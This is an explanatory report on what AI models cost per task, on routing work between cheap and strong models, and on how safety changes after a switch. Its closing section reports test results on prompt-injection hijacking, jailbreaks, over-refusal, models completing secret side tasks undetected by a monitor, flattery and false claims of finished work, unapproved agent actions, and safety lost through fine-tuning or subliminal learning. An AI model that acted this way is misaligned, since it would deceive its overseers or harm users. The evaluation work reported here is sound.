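Depending on effort settings, a model with a higher price per token can cost less per task. GPT-6.1 Sol costs 20 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, but in the October edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Sol at low effort scored 35 for $0.16 per task, while Haiku at xhigh scored 34 for $0.25. Switching reasoning off can also raise the cost per task. Terra scored 30 at $0.23 per task with no reasoning and 29 at $0.07 with a little, perhaps because a model that doesn't plan takes more steps. Low-priced models from other companies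 did worse, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring 31 at $7.77 per task.

An old cheap model can also be poor value. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheap model of a year ago, scores 7 on the current index at $0.53 per task, according to Artificial Analysis. Its successor scores 19 at the lowest effort setting for about $0.04 per task.

In the September comparison, GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 at coding for about 60 percent of the cost, or $7.09 per task. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Neon in line with Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. Many programmers pay for coding agents by subscription, so their bills may be quite different from costs calculated from list prices.

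Using fewer tokens can mean doing a worse job. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work from 44 occupations, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. Astra's rating was about 45 points lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the older and cheaper model.

Like the scores, these costs change with the version of the index. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task in September and $6.24 on the harder version that followed, although its prices had not changed. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put Fable 5 at $2.75 per task. Harder tasks may explain much of the difference between that figure and Fable 5.2's $26.54.

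None of these figures is quite a cost per finished task. Artificial Analysis divides the total cost by the number of tasks, including those the model failed, which makes weak models look cheaper than they are relative to strong ones. Ember scores 36 and GPT-6.2 Astra 62. If those scores were success rates, a solved task would cost about $0.39 on Ember and $6.45 on Astra, so Astra would cost 17 times as much per solved task, compared with 29 times as much per attempted task. Including the cost of checking the work would narrow the gap further.

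CAISI avoided part of this problem by comparing costs only on tasks that both models solved. In April it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini. Every other American model did significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more. Which model was cheaper depended on the mix of tokens in each test, because V4 Pro's list price was more than twice as high for fresh input, but a fifth as much for cached input and about a quarter less for output.

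CAISI's method leaves out the cost of the tasks each model failed. This matters little when the models have similar ability, as these did, but it would make a weak model look much too cheap beside a strong one.

### Uber's code reviews

Uber uses an agent called uReview to check every proposed code change. Medisetty describes a benchmark built from real changes with known bugs, which Uber's engineers graded as easy, medium or hard. They scored ten configurations on cost per review, delays, noise and F1, a score that both false alarms and missed bugs lower. Changing models raised F1 and cut the cost per review.

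The software writer Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that at Uber the most expensive open-weight model cost $0.30 per review, the cheapest frontier model $0.50 and the most expensive frontier model $2.50. The low-priced models therefore did cost less to use at Uber, unlike at Mesa, and a firm can't assume either result for its own work.

An engineer's time is expensive compared with these sums. At a dollar a minute, the 20 cents between the open-weight model and the cheapest frontier model pays for 12 seconds. If the open-weight model raised one extra false alarm in every five reviews, and an engineer needed a minute to dismiss it, that would cancel the saving. The $2.20 difference from the most expensive model pays for about two minutes per review. A missed bug that reaches customers could cost far more than either saving. Uber looks for configurations that no other beats on both cost and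 quality, and keeps retesting because the best choice changes every few weeks.

### Time per task

Speed also matters when somebody is waiting. The times in the table are the number of tokens a model writes divided by its speed, as Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* explains, so they leave out the time an agent spends running tools. The coding index in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* includes that time, so an agent with a fast model can still be slow if it takes many steps.

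The fastest models are cheap ones run at low effort. GPT-6 Luna takes 0.6 minutes per task and GPT-6.1 Terra 1.1 minutes, compared with 41.5 for Fable 5.2 at its highest setting. But cheap models can also be slow. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, costs 13 cents per task but takes 51 minutes.

Effort settings affect time as much as the choice of model does. The scores and times for GPT-6 Astra below come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, and the costs come from the October leaderboard.

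| Effort | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | $6.24 | 19.2 |
| Xhigh | 55 | $3.66 | 9.4 |
| High | 55 | $3.24 | 8.0 |
| Medium | 52 | $2.73 | 6.6 |
| Low | 43 | $1.42 | 3.1 |

Gaining the last two points of score roughly doubles both the cost and the wait. The pattern is similar on long knowledge-work projects. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort took over 36 minutes and cost $17.79 per project, and it met 58 percent of the graders' criteria. At high effort it cost $10.41 and met 56 percent.

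To include waiting time, a firm can multiply the minutes per attempt by the cost of a minute and add the result to the numerator of the formula. If an employee who costs a dollar a minute did nothing else while waiting, an attempt would cost $68 with Fable 5.2, $18 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $3.34 with Muse Ember. The wait would cost more than the tokens for every model in the November table. Most people do other work while an agent runs, so the real cost is usually much lower, but it can be close to these figures when a customer is on the line or a system is down.

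Failures also add to the wait, and some take longer than successes. Uber gave the same model the same question about company data twice. With access to a map of Uber's systems, the agent found the right table in 38 seconds. Without the map, it searched for 20 minutes and wrongly concluded that nobody could query the data.

A stronger model can finish tasks faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. If those scores are success rates, each finished task takes an average of 55 minutes with Astra and 114 with Sol, counting failed attempts. The scores and times come from OpenAI's own simulations, and the company benefits when customers choose the more expensive model.

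A firm in a hurry can run several cheap attempts at once. Four attempts with Muse Ember cost 56 cents, a seventh of the price of one GPT-6.2 Astra attempt, and take little longer than a single Ember attempt. The firm still needs an automatic check to pick out the good result.

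## Dividing work between cheap and strong models

A firm can give most of its work to a cheap model and pay for a strong one only where the cheap model would fail. Some companies now sell this as a service, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy one of them, OpenRouter, for more than $8 billion, according to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*. The main designs differ in who or what decides that a job is hard, and when.

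| Design | Who decides | When | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | A small classifier | Before any model answers | It sends a hard request to the cheap model |
| Cascade | A check on the cheap model's answer | After the answer | The check passes a wrong answer |
| Worker with an advisor | The cheap model | During the task | The cheap model doesn't notice that it needs help |
| Planner with workers | The strong model | At the start and after each report | A worker misreads its instructions or drifts from them |

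### Choosing a model before it answers

A router estimates each model's chance of handling a request correctly and sends it to the cheapest one that will probably succeed. RouteLLM, an influential early router, was trained on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers and cut costs by up to half.

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, built mostly at Microsoft, that picks one of eight models to make an agent's tool calls, the commands with which the agent operates other software. The router is a classifier with 66 million parameters. Its input is the latest message, a shortened list of the available tools and as much of the earlier conversation as fits into 512 tokens. For each model, it estimates the probability that the model will issue the right command. Among the models above 50 percent, it picks the one that cost least on the training requests,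 based on the tokens each model actually used. If no model passes 50 percent, it picks the one with the highest probability. The classifier adds 3 to 17 milliseconds of delay.

| Choice of model | Correct tool calls | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat for everything | 82.3% | $4.31 |
| GPT-5-nano for everything | 79.2% | $0.19 |
| Switchcraft | 82.9% | $0.68 |
| Perfect choice every time | 89.4% | $0.96 |

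Switchcraft matched the best single model at 84 percent lower cost. But a firm could have saved 96 percent by using GPT-5-nano for everything, scoring about three points lower, so most of the saving came from having a good cheap model in the pool. Switchcraft's score of 82.9 percent came from the best of 20 training runs. The average run reached 81.9 percent, slightly below GPT-5.3-chat. On a separate set of requests, the router chose the cheapest correct model 41 percent of the time and a more expensive correct one 42 percent of the time. In 7 percent of cases it picked a model that failed when another would have succeeded, and in the remaining 10 percent every model failed.

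A request's apparent difficulty is a poor guide for a router. *Auto Routing Benchmark*, by LiteLLM, which makes routing software, gave 300 prompts a complexity score based on fixed rules. The score did not predict when the cheap model's answer would be acceptable. The middle-priced model in that test cost 14 times as much as the cheap one and gave worse answers, so a router that sent it requests that looked moderately difficult would have wasted money. In another test, LiteLLM saved the most on short requests. For example, it got the same score on school mathematics at a fifth of the price. It saved the least on repairs to whole software projects, which make up much of the bill, because the classifier rightly did not send them to the cheap model.

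Switching models in the middle of a conversation also costs money, because the new model has no cached copy of the history. Suppose an agent on Claude Opus 5.5 has built up 100,000 tokens. Rereading them from the cache costs 2 cents. If the router moves the next step to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is half the price, processing the whole history again costs 20 cents. LiteLLM avoids this by keeping each conversation on the model that received its first message, but the router then has to choose a model for a long job based on that message alone.

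### How close routers come to a perfect choice

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, calculated how much a firm could gain if it always picked the right model. Most of them work at Martian, a company that develops routers. They ran 21 models, nearly all from 2025, ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks of coding, reasoning, medicine, factual accuracy, following instructions and agent work. Then they simulated an oracle, an imaginary router that knows each model's true chance of success on each question:

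> oracle accuracy = average over all questions of the best model's chance of success

The oracle made 54 percent fewer errors on average than the most accurate single model on each benchmark. When it only had to match that model's accuracy, it cost 85 percent less. The saving ranged from 59 percent on a coding test for agents to over 99 percent on a test of common misconceptions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the hardest agent test in the set, the oracle could match the best model for 25 cents a task instead of $2.61. With no limit on cost, it raised the success rate only from 41 to 49 percent.

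Running each model only once per question overstates how often the oracle can succeed. Suppose two models each have an even chance of answering a question correctly. If each is run once, at least one will be right 75 percent of the time, but no way of choosing between them in advance can do better than 50 percent. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how the oracle's measured success rate would fall with many more runs. Without the correction, the oracle would have looked about a third cheaper than it was.

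The paper also reports 82 percent fewer errors, but for a much more expensive system. Every model makes ten attempts, and a judge assumed to be free and faultless picks out the right answer. The attempts alone cost $9.34 per question on average, 55 times as much as the best single model.

An oracle's score is an upper bound because the oracle chooses between models with their results already known, while a real router has only the request to go on. Suppose one model solves half of a set of questions, another model solves the other half, and nothing in the wording distinguishes the two halves. The oracle scores 100 percent, but no real router can be expected to score more than 50 percent.

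*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) measured how much of the oracle's advantage real routers achieve. With eight small open-weight models on four benchmarks, the oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points. The best router gained 1.4 to 2.6 points, or 7.5 to 14.4 percent of the oracle's gain. After allowing for the number of methods they had tried, the researchers could not rule out that the true gain was zero.

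Part of the oracle's advantage in that study is luck. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. If eight models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 90 percent of the time, but no router could predict which one. However, the fourth benchmark asks for a written number, which is hard to guess, and routers closed no more of the gap to the oracle there. Switchcraft also closed little of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Agarwal and colleagues say it closed 37 percent of the gap measured from GPT-5-nano, but it closed only 9 percent measured from the best single model.

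*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best still fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of an oracle that always picks the best model for each question. The top five methods differed by an average of only 0.22 points. One of them finds the training questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on those. It ranked in the top two on every benchmark, ahead of far more complex methods.

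The routers had mostly learned which models are good overall. They did badly on questions that only a few models could answer, for which the model that is best on average is often the wrong choice. On one benchmark, these questions made up 14 percent of the total but accounted for 65 percent of the gap to the oracle. Routers trailed the oracle by 66 points on these questions and by 7 points on the rest. Lu and colleagues then used over ten times as much training data and larger, better-tuned classifiers, which raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average. They think further progress may require information beyond the question itself, such as the beginning of a model's attempt to answer it.

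*LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, found that several recent routing methods, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. A firm should therefore compare any router with the best single model at each price. It should expect lower bills at about the same quality rather than better answers.

### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade puts the decision after the cheap model's answer, when there is something to inspect. The cheap model does the job and a check accepts or rejects the result. If the check rejects it, the strong model does the job again. FrugalGPT, a system from 2023, pioneered cascades that learn when to move up to a dearer model. The expected cost of a job is:

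> cost per job = cheap cost + checking cost + escalation rate × strong cost

The escalation rate is the share of jobs that go on to the strong model. It includes the failures that the check catches and any correct answers that it rejects by mistake. The error rate has two parts as well:

> error rate = failures the check misses + escalated jobs that the strong model gets wrong

In the earlier example, a cheap model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 75 percent of the time, while a frontier model costs $2.00 and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Suppose the check is free, accepts every correct answer, and misses the same share of failures on all kinds of job, and that the frontier model can do everything the cheap one can. Out of 100 jobs, the cheap model then fails 25, and the frontier model would fail 10 of those 25.

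| Failures the check misses | Jobs escalated per 100 | Cost per job | Wrong results per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | $0.60 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | $0.50 | 13 |
| 50% | 12.5 | $0.35 | 17.5 |
| All | 0 | $0.10 | 25 |
| Frontier model for every job | – | $2.00 | 10 |

With a perfect check, the cascade makes as few errors as the frontier model at 30 percent of the cost. With a check that misses one failure in five, it saves $150 per 100 jobs but leaves three more wrong results, so it is worthwhile only if each wrong result costs less than $50. A worse check also lowers the bill, because fewer jobs go to the frontier model. A manager who sees the cost of a cascade fall should find out whether the cheap model has improved or the check is catching fewer of its mistakes.

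Rejecting correct answers costs money but does little harm to quality. If the check also rejected a tenth of the cheap model's correct answers, 7.5 more jobs in every 100 would go to the frontier model, at an extra 15 cents per job.

With a free check, a cascade saves money as long as:

> escalation rate < 1 − cheap cost ÷ strong cost

In the example the limit is 95 percent, so almost any cascade would save money. The limit is far lower when the two models cost nearly the same per task, as Kimi K3.1 Pro ($3.68) and GPT-6.2 Astra ($4.00) did on the Intelligence Index in November. A cascade from Kimi to Astra would lose money if it escalated more than 8 percent of tasks. The user also has to wait for both models on every escalated task.

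Cascades work best when software can check the cheap model's answers. Asking the cheap model to check itself works much less well, because small models tend to overrate their own work.

The tasks sent to the strong model can also take most of the budget. Microsoft's security system leaves the hardest 10 percent of tasks to GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 cost 20 times as much per task as the small model, those tasks would account for 69 percent of the spending. Suleyman doesn't say how the system recognises the hardest problems or how often the small model reaches its 90 percent target. The reported 50 percent saving is relative to Anthropic's Mythos, so it doesn't show how much cheaper the system is than GPT-5.4 alone.

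### A cheap worker that can ask for help

In a long task, the difficult part may appear only after dozens of easy steps. Some firms therefore give the cheap model the whole task and let it call a strong model as one of its tools. The cheap model sends a question or a draft and uses the reply to continue the task.

Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, tested this with Fireworks, which hosts and trains open-weight models. They used 100 tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model receives a client's documents and a partner's instructions and has to produce a finished piece of legal work. Lawyers and other experts wrote criteria for each task, and the work passes only if it meets all of them. GLM-5.1 did the tasks and could consult Claude Opus 4.7, which it did 0.83 times per task on average, mostly while checking its drafts.

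| System | Tasks passed out of 100 | Cost of the run | Cost per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 alone | 12 | $121 | $10 |
| GLM-5.1 with Opus 4.7 as advisor | 18 | $368 | $20 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 | $68 |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 11 | $75 | $7 |
| Kimi K2.6, trained on successful attempts | 15 | $84 | $6 |

The pair cost 2.6 times less than Opus alone and passed four more tasks. The saving is large enough to trust, but the lead in quality could be luck. Even if the pair passed all 14 tasks that Opus passed plus four others, luck alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. Fireworks earns its money from open-weight models, and it estimated the costs itself from list prices.

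GLM-5.1 alone cost even less per passed task, but somebody has to read all 100 documents to find the good ones. The pair becomes cheaper per passed task once that reading costs more than about $4 a document, and a lawyer's time costs far more than that. The trained version of Kimi K2.6 came close to the pair for less than a quarter of the pair's running cost, although the $84 excludes training.

By July, Harvey was using GLM-5.2 for routine work and Claude Fable 5 for hard cases, according to 锦缎 (2026), in *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了*, a Chinese commentary that draws on a Wall Street Journal report. GLM-5.2 has a tool for judging whether a task is too hard, and Fable 5 takes over if it is. Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, said the company was trying several such arrangements to cut costs without losing performance, but the article gives no figures for this one. In Artificial Analysis's own version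 of the legal benchmark, run that month, GLM-5.2 met 91.0 percent of the individual criteria, while Fable 5 met 93.6 percent at about $18.90 per task. A gap that small gives a firm good reason to save Fable for tasks where the last few criteria matter.

All these arrangements rely on the cheap model to detect when it needs help. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) argue that current models are bad at detecting where their reasoning fails. Their system, ARIA, instead uses a separate controller that learns when advice is worth its price. The firm sets that price and can change it later without retraining either model. On three agent benchmarks, two in coding and command-line work and one in customer service, ARIA closed 44 to 81 percent of the gap between the cheap model and the strong one, at less than half the strong model's cost. For example, if the cheap model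 finished 50 percent of tasks and the strong one 70 percent, ARIA would finish between 59 and 66 percent.

This is a much larger share of the gap than routers recover, but the two results measure the gap against different targets. ARIA's target is the strong model's success rate, which a firm can always reach by consulting that model often enough. The routing studies use an oracle that outperforms every model in the pool. Even so, a controller that monitors the work as it proceeds has more information than a classifier that uses only the request.

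### A strong planner with cheap workers

The strong model can also break a job into parts, write instructions for each, assign them to cheap models and combine their reports. *Delegent* (2026) describes a system of this kind built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A frontier model first classifies the task as coding or search, and the system loads the matching tools. The main agent runs on the frontier model and its helpers run on a small one. The helpers can work in parallel, and each returns only a final report.

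Much of the saving comes from the short reports, because they leave the frontier model with less history to reread. Suppose a helper reads 60,000 tokens of files and writes a 1,000-token report. Over the next 40 steps, the frontier model rereads a total of 40,000 tokens instead of 2.4 million, which costs 2 cents instead of 96 at GPT-6.2 Astra's cached price. The risk is that the report leaves out a detail the frontier model needed.

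*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) compares pairings of a planner model and a worker model on five benchmarks. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.6 planning for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 80.6 percent. Opus in both roles scored 80.2 percent and cost about five times as much. Which model plans can make a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro planning for Tencent's Hunyuan-3-preview scored 65.8 percent, but the same two models with their roles reversed scored 31.1 percent.

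The stronger model is sometimes more useful as the worker than as the planner. On a medical benchmark that involves a lot of tool use, Opus 4.6 as the worker scored between 86.7 and 93.3 percent with every planner. When most of the difficulty is in carrying out the steps, a firm may do better to pay for a strong worker. Mixed pairs scored highest on all five benchmarks, partly because eight models make 56 mixed pairs and only eight unmixed ones. A mixed pair will therefore often score highest by chance, and several of the top pairs had scores too close to rank.

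*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) describes cheap workers such as GPT-5-mini that announced what they intended to do, when the manager needed them to run the commands and report the results. With strict instructions, the team solved 26 of 50 coding tasks, and in eight cases the worker changed nothing because the manager had misjudged how the code was organised. With more freedom, the team solved 27, but workers made unrelated changes or abandoned the plan. When workers had freedom on the first attempt and strict corrections afterwards, the team solved 31, though the gain of five tasks over strict instructions alone could partly be luck.

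Splitting work between a planner and a worker brings little benefit if both use the same model. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared this setup with a single agent. The split helped weaker models slightly, made Opus 4.6 worse on one of the software platforms, and consistently cost more, so any saving has to come from using a cheaper model as the worker.

A firm can also divide the work by phase, which is easier to recognise than difficulty. In a LiteLLM test of 12 tasks, DeepSeek's V4 Flash explored the code, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the results and Claude Opus 5 made the edits. Exploration took 73 percent of the steps and cost 14 cents in total, while Opus took 14 percent of the steps and cost $2.56, about four-fifths of the bill. LiteLLM reports a saving of 46 percent at the same quality, but 12 tasks are too few to detect a modest loss of quality.

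The coding company Cursor found a larger cost difference when it built a web browser from scratch twice, according to 锦缎. The build with GPT-5.5 alone cost slightly over $10,000, while the build with Cursor's own Composer model and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1,339. But the two builds used different strong models, so dividing the work may not explain the whole difference. The article doesn't compare the quality of the browsers.

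### What it costs to set up

Firms that report such savings usually count only what they pay for tokens. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026), published by O'Reilly in December, describes an experiment on a banking benchmark. The same prompt can make different models fail in different ways, so Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model, and in one configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. He measured success at three budget levels on tasks not used for tuning. The 7 percent in the title excludes developer time. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which a benchmark provides but many firms would have to build.

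How quickly that work pays for itself depends on how much the firm spends on models. Suppose a developer takes 80 hours to adapt the system at $60 an hour, for a total of $4,800. A firm that spends $1,000 a month on a frontier model would save $930 a month and recover the cost in just over five months. A firm that spends $50,000 a month would recover it in about three days.

The smaller firm may never get its five months, because the best cheap model could change before then and the firm would have to adapt its prompts again. Suleyman recommends building the harness, memory and tools separately from any one model, so that a firm can replace a model without rebuilding the rest. The firm would still have to test every replacement, including its safeguards, which can differ a good deal between the cheap model and the strong one.

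## Safety and security after a switch

A firm that replaces a model also replaces some of the protections around it. Developers train models to refuse to write malware, for example, and to ignore commands that strangers hide in emails. The provider adds filters, separate programs that scan requests and answers, block some of them and flag suspicious accounts. The firm adds its own controls, such as limits on what an agent can open, rules about which actions need a person's approval, and logs. How much of this protection remains after a switch depends on where the firm moves.

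| The firm moves to | Trained behaviour | Provider's filters | The firm's own controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller model from the same company | New, but from similar training | Same company, often a lighter set | Unchanged |
| Another company's model | New | New, with different rules | Unchanged, but prompts may need rewriting |
| Open weights run by a hosting company | New | Whatever the host adds, which may be nothing | Unchanged |
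| Open weights on the firm's own servers | New, and anyone with access to the weights can alter it | None, unless the firm builds them | Unchanged, but more depends on them |

### What the provider's filters add

Safeguards matter most when the model itself is easy to hijack. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, 31.5 percent of hijacking attempts succeeded without the company's extra safeguards and 0.5 percent with them, according to VentureBeat. Attempts would succeed about 60 times as often against a self-hosted model with the same trained resistance but no such safeguards as against the product Anthropic sells. Better training shrinks this difference. Anthropic (2026) reports that two of 2,800 attempts hijacked Claude Fable 5.1 while it operated a computer, and that adding safeguards left the rate unchanged at 0.07 percent.

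Companies also fit their filters to what each model can do. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3 percent of the challenges in a test of multi-stage hacking, compared with 46.1 percent for Sonnet 5.5 and 67.6 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gives Haiku somewhat looser cybersecurity filters than its other recent models. These filters allow more defensive work but still block penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Opus 5.5 also has biology filters that restrict some legitimate research, while those on Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are narrower. A biology laboratory that switches from Opus to Haiku may therefore have less of its work refused.

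OpenAI monitors every request in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, looking for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this monitoring as new. GPT-6 Sol and Luna have the safeguards OpenAI designed for the GPT-5.6 models, so a firm moving its agents from Astra to Luna should ask whether the monitoring still covers them.

Firms that use a model through its programming interface (API) miss some protections that the seller's own app provides. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 responded safely to 99.71 percent of harmful requests when it had a near-final version of the app's standing instructions. Without any standing instructions, it did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about weapons. Anthropic advises developers who use the API to add their own safeguards.

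### Small and large models of one generation

Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much per token as Opus 5.5 on short prompts. Anthropic tested both without its extra safeguards, so these results mainly reflect training:

| Measure | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked within 15 attempts | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Refused harmful coding requests | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Refused harmful tasks on a computer | 82.6% | 79.5% |
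| Completed a secret side task undetected, with its reasoning hidden from the monitor | 6% | 49% |

The hijacking figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. Attackers hijacked Haiku within 15 attempts 24.4 percent of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, 4.0 percent when it used tools and 0.2 percent when it wrote code. A firm could therefore use Haiku for coding and keep a stronger model for work on screen.

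In a second test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 54 coding and computer scenarios. Fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeeded against Haiku 5.5, about the same rate as against Anthropic's best models. But Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models, and it might succeed more often if trained against the new ones.

The differences in refusals are small. Haiku's three-point lead on the 112 harmful computer tasks amounts to three or four tasks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model also refused the fewest malicious coding requests of the models tested, but it helped the most with legitimate security work.

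For false statements, the closest comparison is between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which costs half as much. Another AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery or claiming to have finished an unfinished task, and Opus did better on most of the eight. On factual questions without web access, Sonnet scored below every other Claude model in the test except its predecessor. But Sonnet gave in less often than Opus when users pressed the models to say things they believed to be false. When the answer to a programming task was already available on the computer, Sonnet was also slightly less likely to use it without telling the user. Overall, Sonnet gets more facts wrong than Opus but is not clearly less honest about its own work.

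OpenAI tested its GPT-6 models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The figures are the shares of harmful requests that each model refused:

| Subject of the request | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 77.0% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
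| Violence, severe | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Hacking | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

Attackers had designed the prompts to defeat OpenAI's earlier models, so real users would get past the safeguards far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger model of the previous generation, refused between 6 and 59 percent of them, far fewer than even Luna. Luna clearly trails Sol on biology and moderate violence but leads on hacking. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones.

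OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 models and Astra in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. It counted unintended outcomes such as leaked data or unapproved purchases.

| Share of tasks with an unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules on when to ask for approval | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With such rules | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

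Among the GPT-5.6 models, the middle one did best, and the cheapest did about as well as the most expensive. Telling the model when to stop and ask made far more difference than its size, and cut Luna's unauthorised transactions from 33.5 to 5.3 percent. OpenAI gives its users these rules by default, but a firm that runs an open-weight model has to write them itself.

### Open-weight models in government tests

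In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that found much larger gaps. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow hidden malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

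The announcement quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", which gives some reason to suspect that the agency wanted a bad result. However, the agency assessed GLM-5.2 more favourably ten months later, which suggests that its tests can detect an improvement.

CAISI placed GLM-5.2 in a simulated workspace with emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained hidden instructions. CAISI started with 31 publicly known attacks and, for each of four malicious goals and three kinds of data, found the one that worked best on each model. It then measured how often that attack succeeded in new scenarios. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

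CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it covered only one malicious goal and one kind of data, with five runs per model. CAISI therefore says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

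GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. It never refused on ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws, though these tasks did not state a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were right.

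In these comparisons, CAISI ran the American models with their companies' filters on, as customers get them, and ran GLM-5.2 with no added filters, as a firm would get it by downloading the weights. Some of the gap may therefore come from the missing filters rather than from differences in training. This is the right comparison for a firm that plans to host the model itself, since the firm would have to close the gap on its own. A firm that buys GLM-5.2 from a host should ask which filters the host adds and test that service.

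How much these refusals matter depends on who can talk to the model. A public chatbot could give strangers dangerous answers in the firm's name. A model that sorts invoices in a closed system won't be asked about biology, but it reads documents from outsiders, so resistance to hijacking matters more.

### What tuning, distillation and quantization do to safety

Companies usually wait until late in training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo further on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, then gave each model 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that drew a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3 to 16 percent for Llama and from 5.5 to 32 percent for GPT-3.5.

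Both models are old, and newer ones may stay safer after tuning. But the experiment resembles what a firm does when it tunes a model on its own records, so the firm should measure refusals again afterwards. It can also limit the loss of safety by adding examples of safe responses to harmful requests to its training data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) that models became much safer when such examples made up about 3 percent of the training data. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless requests that merely looked dangerous.

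A distilled model has a similar problem, since it learns to refuse only if its training text contains refusals, and collections of worked mathematics rarely do. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek distilled from R1 was less safe than the ordinary Llama 3.3 it started from. The same distillation raised the mathematics score from 22.5 to 70 percent, so a buyer looking only at capability would have missed the decline in safety.

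Student models can also pick up traits that are not visible in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this "subliminal learning". They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on about 10,000 of these outputs. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. In another experiment, the teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations from its output, but the student still gave harmful answers to almost 10 percent of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

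The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A firm that trains a Llama model on text from Claude therefore has little reason to worry about it, although the student can still learn whatever is visible in the text. The effect could still occur when developers distil several specialists into one model of the same origin, as DeepSeek did for V4. The experiments also trained students on a single kind of text, whereas developers normally mix in much other material, which may dilute the trait.

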